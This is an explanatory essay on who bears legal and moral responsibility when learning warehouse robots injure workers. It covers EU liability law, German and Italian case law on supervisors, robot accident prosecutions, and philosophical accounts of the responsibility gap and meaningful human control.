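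By October 2020 Parliament had dropped electronic personality. It instead recommended making operators liable for damage caused by high-risk AI, as reported in The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators*. Its definition of an operator included anyone who continuously supplied a system with data and essential backend support, which could have covered the picking robots' model supplier. Liability would have been strict, so the picker would not have had to prove a defect.

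In September 2022 the Commission proposed a weaker measure, the AI Liability Directive, which kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have demanded evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. For example, if a company had broken a duty to monitor its system, and this had probably influenced the output, the victim would not have had to prove exactly how.

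The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It decided to do so on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

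Parliament's internal market committee called the AI Liability Directive "premature and unnecessary" because the AI Act and the new product liability rules had not yet taken effect, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. The committee also criticised the Commission's impact assessment for relying on hypothetical cases and feared lawsuits paid for by outside investors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)).

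Supporters used the same concern to argue for the directive. Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Axel Voss, who steered the file through Parliament, said the directive could bring together the 27 different liability laws that already existed. Virkkunen had a point, because the proposal would have let states keep rules more favourable to victims. But without a directive, nothing stops the laws from diverging further.

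The debate returned in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members called for the directive's revival and the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission blamed national governments' reluctance and pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Soares also quotes the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei's objection that fines punish companies without compensating anyone. Benifei is right, and the AI Act is a particularly weak answer for robots because its high-risk requirements no longer apply to machinery directly.

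The withdrawal changes little for the injured picker, though. If the detector or the update was at fault, the new product liability rules already give her disclosure and presumptions, and she does not have to prove fault. If the employer overloaded its supervisor, the obstacle in Germany is the employer's immunity, which easier proof of fault would not remove. The people who lose most are those the Product Liability Directive does not cover. Recital 24 excludes discrimination and purely financial loss, so a picker who loses her bonus because of a biased ranking program has to rely on other laws, and proving how the program reached its score can be the main difficulty.

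A study that the European Parliament published in July 2025 found both directives insufficient and called for strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. Under such a regime, the picker would not have to prove a defect. But its scope would depend on the AI Act's classification, so it would cover the robot with a frozen built-in detector only on the broad reading of "self-evolving".

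Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The first two were the core of the withdrawn directive.

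## Can the supervising worker be held responsible?

Yes, but usually only if the supervisor knew or should have known of the danger, and had the power and time to prevent the harm. A supervisor who had a stop button but no warning normally does not meet the first condition. Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation imposes duties on supervisors personally, so any legal responsibility comes from employment, insurance and criminal law, which differ between countries.

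| Kind of responsibility | Who decides | What she must have known | What power and time she must have had |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discipline or dismissal | The employer, then a labour court if she sues | The rule or instruction she broke | A workload that let her follow it |
| Damages | The employer or accident insurer, then a court | A danger that a careful supervisor would have noticed | A reasonable way to avoid the harm |
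| Criminal negligence | A prosecutor and a criminal court | That someone could get hurt, as far as she personally could foresee it | An action that would have prevented the injury |
| Moral blame | Colleagues, the victim, the public | Enough to see that she ought to act | A real chance to act, at a cost one can fairly ask of her |

The EU's Framework Directive, *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), also gives workers duties. Article 13 requires each worker to take care "as far as possible" of her own safety and that of people affected by her work, in line with her training and her employer's instructions. If nobody told the supervisor that the robots brake later on a wet floor, she does not breach this duty by failing to allow for it.

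Under Article 5(3), these duties don't affect the employer's responsibility, so a warehouse operator can't defend itself before the labour inspectorate by pointing to its supervisor's mistake. The article doesn't give the supervisor immunity, however, and she and her employer can both be responsible for the same accident. *No fault liability is not the only way according to ECJ* explains that Member States may choose the form of the employer's responsibility but may not restrict its scope in a way that undermines the directive. A national law that excused employers whenever a trained supervisor was on duty would probably breach that limit.

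### Discipline and dismissal

Discipline is the quickest sanction, because the employer decides first and a court examines the decision only if the worker sues. In Germany, she has three weeks to challenge a dismissal. For ordinary misconduct, the employer normally has to prove that she committed a breach she could have avoided, and must usually have already warned her about similar behaviour. The court then weighs her interests against the employer's.

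The supervisor who closed the alarm about weak brakes was watching fourteen robots instead of the permitted six. At two alerts per robot an hour and two minutes per alert, the alerts alone fill 56 minutes of every hour. An employer that dismissed her would have to explain how she was supposed to read them properly. It would have a much stronger case against a supervisor who taped down the button that confirms her presence and left to smoke, since she knew the rule and could easily have followed it.

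A supervisor's written defence can also reappear in a criminal trial. In *Cass. pen., Sez. IV, Sent., (data ud. 30/01/2024) 20/02/2024, n. 7415* (2024), a judgment of Italy's Corte di Cassazione about a chemical accident, the criminal file included the statement that a front-line supervisor had submitted in his company's disciplinary proceedings. Unlike overseers on digital platforms, a warehouse supervisor has only limited protection against reprisals.

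### Paying for the damage

If the supervisor's mistake wrecks a robot, the employer may claim the cost from her. German labour courts limit this claim by the degree of negligence, a rule that since 1994 has covered all work done for the employer's business:

- For slight negligence, such as a slip of the finger on the wrong robot's icon, she pays nothing.
- For ordinary negligence, the court divides the cost. It considers her pay, how error-prone the work is and whether the employer could have insured the loss.
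- For gross negligence she normally pays everything, but the court can reduce the sum if it is out of proportion to her pay.
- For intentional damage she pays in full.

In Germany, the employer has to prove that the worker was at fault. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court upheld an award of €3,840, a year's wages, against a part-time cleaner at a radiology practice. She had tried to silence an alarm on a scanner but pressed the emergency stop for its magnet, which cost the practice tens of thousands of euros. In France, an employee normally owes her employer damages only if she intended to harm it.

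The German rule rests on the idea that the employer should bear losses from the work because it organises the work and profits from it. This reasoning applies even more strongly to learning machines, since the employer chose a robot whose behaviour can change, while the supervisor often finds out about a change only when something goes wrong.

If the supervisor injures a colleague through gross negligence, the German accident insurer can also recover its costs from her. *Regressansprüche bei Vernachlässigung von Kontrollpflichten im Gefahrenbereich* (Konradi, 2024) discusses such a case, which the regional court in Itzehoe decided in February 2024. A fitter had entered a machine's safety cage to repair a fault. His superior saw him go in, then closed the door and started the machine, which injured the fitter very severely.

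The superior claimed that he had left for two or three minutes, found the door open, seen nobody inside, called out a warning and turned the key. The court did not believe him and was convinced that he had locked the cage and started the machine at once. It added that he would have been grossly negligent even by his own account, because he knew the fitter had gone in, could see most of the cage from the door, and should have realised that a shout was not enough in a noisy hall. The court left the amount he owes to later proceedings, and the insurer may waive part of its claim in view of his finances.

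He knew of the danger and had the power and plenty of time to prevent it. A robot supervisor is in a similar position if she sends a technician to a jammed robot and then restarts it remotely without checking that the technician has left. Unlike him, she could argue that the Machinery Regulation requires a robot to perform its safety functions by itself when it receives a remote order. A court would probably let her rely on a person detector, unless she knew it was faulty. Her position is very different from his if another robot hits someone at a blind corner while she is helping the technician.

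### Criminal negligence

A conviction for negligence generally requires a breach of a duty of care, an injury that the defendant could foresee, and a causal link between the two. German courts also consider the defendant's personal abilities, so an untrained temporary worker is harder to convict than an experienced shift leader.

Most accusations against a supervisor will concern something she failed to do. German criminal law punishes a failure to prevent an injury only if the person had a legal duty to prevent it. In *Verurteilung wegen fahrlässiger Tötung u.a. (durch Unterlassen) nach Deckeneinsturz auf Baustelle* (2023), the Landsberg local court derived such duties from the roles of site manager, managing director and client, and from the Occupational Safety and Health Act. It sentenced one defendant to a year and two months after a ceiling collapse killed four people. A robot supervisor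 probably acquires a narrower duty when she accepts the job of watching the machines. German employers can also transfer their safety duties in writing to reliable and competent people, and a supervisor who signs such a document takes on considerably more risk.

For omissions, German courts also require near certainty that the missing action would have prevented the injury. Suppose a screen shows an alert two seconds before a robot hits a picker, and the supervisor needs three seconds to find the right robot and press stop. Her failure to press it did not cause the injury. But if the screen had shown for two weeks that the robot was braking late, she would have had hundreds of chances to take it out of service. The criminal case against her is therefore much stronger if she ignored a slow decline than if she missed a sudden fault.

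A supervisor can be held responsible for an accident even if nobody reported the fault that caused it. *La Corte di Cassazione sui compiti di controllo del preposto* (Deflorio, 2022) describes an Italian case in which a lift at a pharmaceutical company crushed a worker's thumb. The lift did not work properly at the end of its travel, so the workers had got used to guiding it with one hand to avoid spilling tablets. Their front-line supervisor (*preposto*) argued that nobody had reported the fault to him. The Cassation court rejected his appeal because everyone in the department knew about the fault and he had a duty to keep checking the machines and the work.

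Since 2021 a *preposto* must also correct unsafe behaviour and, if it continues, stop the worker. Because a *preposto* directs people, the role probably covers a shift leader who directs the pickers and watches the robots, but not an employee who only watches robots on a screen.

The 2024 Italian judgment shows how a court can hold two people responsible for different failures. A worker suffered serious burns when a jar of toxic chemical exploded as a colleague loosened the lid with pliers. The supervisor had introduced the unsuitable jars and had once had someone open one in the same way, but he had not reported the problem. The manager responsible for safety at the site had not updated the risk assessment when the supplier switched from small bottles to 160-kilogram drums. The Corte di Cassazione rejected both appeals, including the supervisor's argument that his shift had ended when the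 jar exploded. The manager complained that one lawyer had defended them both, although the supervisor was accused of failing to inform him. The court did not accept this as a ground for annulling the judgment, but a worker who supervises a robot would still be wise to have a different lawyer from her employer.

Italian courts also do not let employers blame workers for accidents on badly protected machines. In *Cassazione Penale, Sez. 4, 03 febbraio 2016, n. 4501* (2016), about a hand caught in a mixer, the Corte di Cassazione repeated that an injured worker does not share responsibility if the employer's safety system has evident flaws. This principle covers injured workers, but a supervisor could use the same reasoning if the robots had no fixed speed limit at corners.

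Because learning machines can behave unpredictably, there is also the question of whether the accidents they cause are foreseeable. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, doubt that unpredictability alone excuses the people who use a robot, because those people know it can behave unexpectedly. They would limit criminal liability to people who fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk. Most supervisors can't change the software, so for them reasonable measures are reporting odd behaviour and withdrawing the robot when in doubt.

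### Prosecutions after robot accidents

The best-known European case is a 2015 death at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant, near Kassel. A contractor's employee in his early twenties was helping to install a stationary robot when it gripped him and crushed him against a metal plate. Volkswagen's spokesman blamed human error within days, according to DW's *Volkswagen* (2015). The contractor had not yet formally handed over the line to Volkswagen, and prosecutors were considering whether to bring charges and against whom.

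The prosecutor's office described its investigation as a procedural step in a case of unnatural death, according to WTVR's *Car assembly line robot kills worker in Germany* (2015). No outcome appears to be on the public record. Universität Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, an information sheet on criminal product liability from 2018 or later, still uses the death as an example of an open question of fault.

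Two other cases ended with fines for companies. In June 2007, a maintenance worker in Bålsta, Sweden, thought he had cut the power to a robot that lifted heavy rocks, but it grabbed him by the head. He survived with four broken ribs. The prosecutor settled for a fine of 25,000 kronor against the company but also put part of the blame on the worker, according to The Local's *Robot attacked Swedish factory worker* (2009). In Ireland, a court fined N&C Enterprises €75,000 in May 2025 after the company pleaded guilty over the death of its employee Luis Borges. A rotating robotic arm killed him after he entered the danger zone through a retrofitted gate that bypassed the machine's safety features. The Health and Safety Authority's *Kildare company fined €75,000 after worker was struck and killed* (2025) names no individual defendant.

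None of these cases involves a learning machine, and there appears to be no documented European prosecution that does. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, lists the Baunatal case, but with a note that the robot had no link to AI.

Accidents with ordinary machines show when prosecutors do charge individuals. Two recent examples involve people who directly controlled the machine:

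- The public prosecutor in Dresden charged a forklift driver with negligent homicide after he ran over a 20-year-old colleague at a steelworks, according to Staatsanwaltschaft Dresden's *Tödlicher Gabelstaplerunfall in Riesa* (2021).
- Hungarian prosecutors charged a managing director who had test-started a concrete mixer from a control room with no view of the work area, while his electrician was underneath. They want a suspended sentence and a ban on running businesses that involve construction work or heavy machinery, according to hirado.hu's *Végzetes hiba a telephelyen* (2026).

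In Örebro, Sweden, a prosecutor instead took action against a company after a lift inside a bakery machine crushed a man to death while he was fixing a stoppage with the power still on. The prosecutor wants a fine of 1.5 million kronor because of poor training, according to Arbetet's *Man klämdes till döds på bageri* (2026). The company denies any failing.

National law explains part of this pattern. Irish courts can convict a company, and Swedish prosecutors can seek a corporate fine. German criminal law applies only to human beings, while companies face regulatory fines. A German prosecutor who believes that a death resulted from a crime therefore has to find a person to charge, and the supervisor named on the shift plan is easier to identify than the engineer who approved the software.

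### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the companies behind it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people and components share control of an automated system, including its designers, its software, the managers who set staffing levels and the operator.
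2. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator the emergencies, often with little practice and poor information.
3. The law and the public still tend to look for one person who was in charge when the accident happened.
4. The operator is visibly there, with a hand near the controls, while the designers made their decisions months earlier and somewhere else.
5. Blame therefore falls on the operator out of proportion to the control that person had.

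The evidence on human limits supports the second step. Steps three and four concern how people assign blame, and Elish supports them mainly with two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a misleading indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after its speed readings failed, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. These accidents show that people can assign blame in this way, but not how often they do, and the Air France pilots did make serious mistakes.

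The European robot cases only partly fit her account. Volkswagen's quick reference to human error fits, although it may have been correct, but the fines in Ireland and Sweden went to companies. The closest match is from the United States, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking away from the road. The car's software detected the victim more than five seconds before impact but did not classify her as a pedestrian, and it sounded an alert only in the last fraction of a second. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed at her only task, but Uber had designed a system that relied on constant attention from someone with almost nothing to do.

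A supervisor with a stop button but no warning is in the position that Elish describes. The button may make things worse for her, because others can say that she could have stopped the robot. The legal tests protect her fairly well if a court applies them carefully, but they protect her less from her manager's opinion, a transfer to a worse shift, or colleagues who remember only that she was on duty. A record of the alerts she received would help her most, but the Machinery Regulation does not clearly require one.

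### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. Because a learning machine's behaviour comes from its experience, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it well enough to be in control. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

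This argument excuses the supervisor who had no warning, but it excuses the manufacturer just as easily, which is hard to accept. A manufacturer that can't predict exactly how its robot will take a corner can still predict that the robot might go too fast, and can set a maximum speed. The argument is therefore strongest for machines that learn without limits, which the Machinery Regulation does not allow. It is weaker for frozen and periodically updated models, because someone decides to release each version and can test it first. A moral gap remains, because a robot may hurt somebody even when everybody has taken reasonable care. The victim can then get compensation without anyone deserving blame.

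Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), because he thinks responsibility comes in several forms. Someone can be answerable, meaning that others may ask for her reasons, without being accountable in the sense of deserving anger or punishment. People can also accept responsibility for putting things right in the future. In his view, if one form doesn't fit a case, another usually will, so new technology does not leave us with no one to hold responsible.

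On this view the supervisor should answer questions after the accident. If she says that the screen showed a normal robot and that nobody had mentioned the update, she has answered fully, and the manager who received the release notes should answer next. The weakness is that knowing who must answer does not show whether any of them deserves blame, which was Matthias's question. An employer could also misuse the idea by naming someone in advance to "take responsibility" and giving that person no power. Still, an accident investigation should work much as Tigard suggests, because its main purpose is to find out what to change.

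### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what would have to be true for people to remain responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions:

- Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A robot that speeds up at a blind corner because its score rewards faster deliveries fails this condition, since the presence of people is a reason to slow down.
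- Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the system's design or use must understand what it can do and also understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to be watching. A robot with a well-chosen speed limit can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is at the screen, and a stop button does not guarantee that control. The supervisor who got no warning does not satisfy the tracing condition, because she didn't know that version 9 corners faster than version 8. The engineer who approved the release might satisfy it. If that engineer didn't understand the change either, nobody had meaningful control, and the manufacturer should not have released the version.

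The conditions are hard to measure because the paper does not specify how much understanding is enough. A company might also try to meet the second one by sending a supervisor on a course and having her sign a form, but the condition depends on what she understands. For an employer, the more practical lesson is to find out before each update who understands the change, and to make sure that this person has the power to delay it.

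### Unions, and the case for holding some supervisors to account

Trade unions want responsibility to stay with designers, manufacturers and employers, not fall on the supervising worker. Designers and manufacturers decide how the robot behaves, the employer decides how many robots one person watches, and these companies have the money and insurance to pay. Unions also fear that employers will treat human oversight as a reason to blame the overseer. UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions, demanded in its 2017 principles on AI that legal responsibility for a robot always rest with a person, never with the robot.

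As a general rule this is right, and Article 5(3) of the Framework Directive already supports it for employers. But a supervisor should sometimes be responsible. If she knows that a robot brakes late and clears the warning to meet a target, she exposes pickers, who can't see the alerts on her screen, to a risk they had no chance to avoid. The superior in Itzehoe did something similar. Society holds crane operators and train drivers responsible for such decisions, and a supervisor with real authority over a fleet has a comparable job. If she could never be held responsible, employers would also have a reason not to give her that authority.

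There is a case for holding the supervising worker responsible only if her employer has given her the information, time and training to do the job, and has not punished earlier decisions to stop the machine. The case covers deliberate or reckless conduct, such as switching off alerts, confirming her presence while she is absent, or restarting a robot next to someone she knows is there. It does not cover slow reactions or failing to notice a gradual change in a robot's cornering speed.

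The strongest objection to holding the worker responsible is that fear of punishment stops people from reporting mistakes, and a warehouse needs those reports to discover that its robots' behaviour has changed. In aviation, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 addresses this problem by protecting staff who report safety incidents from reprisals by their employer, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. No comparable EU rule covers robots in warehouses. A works council and an employer could include the same protection in a works agreement, but it would bind only the employer, not the public prosecutor or the accident insurer.
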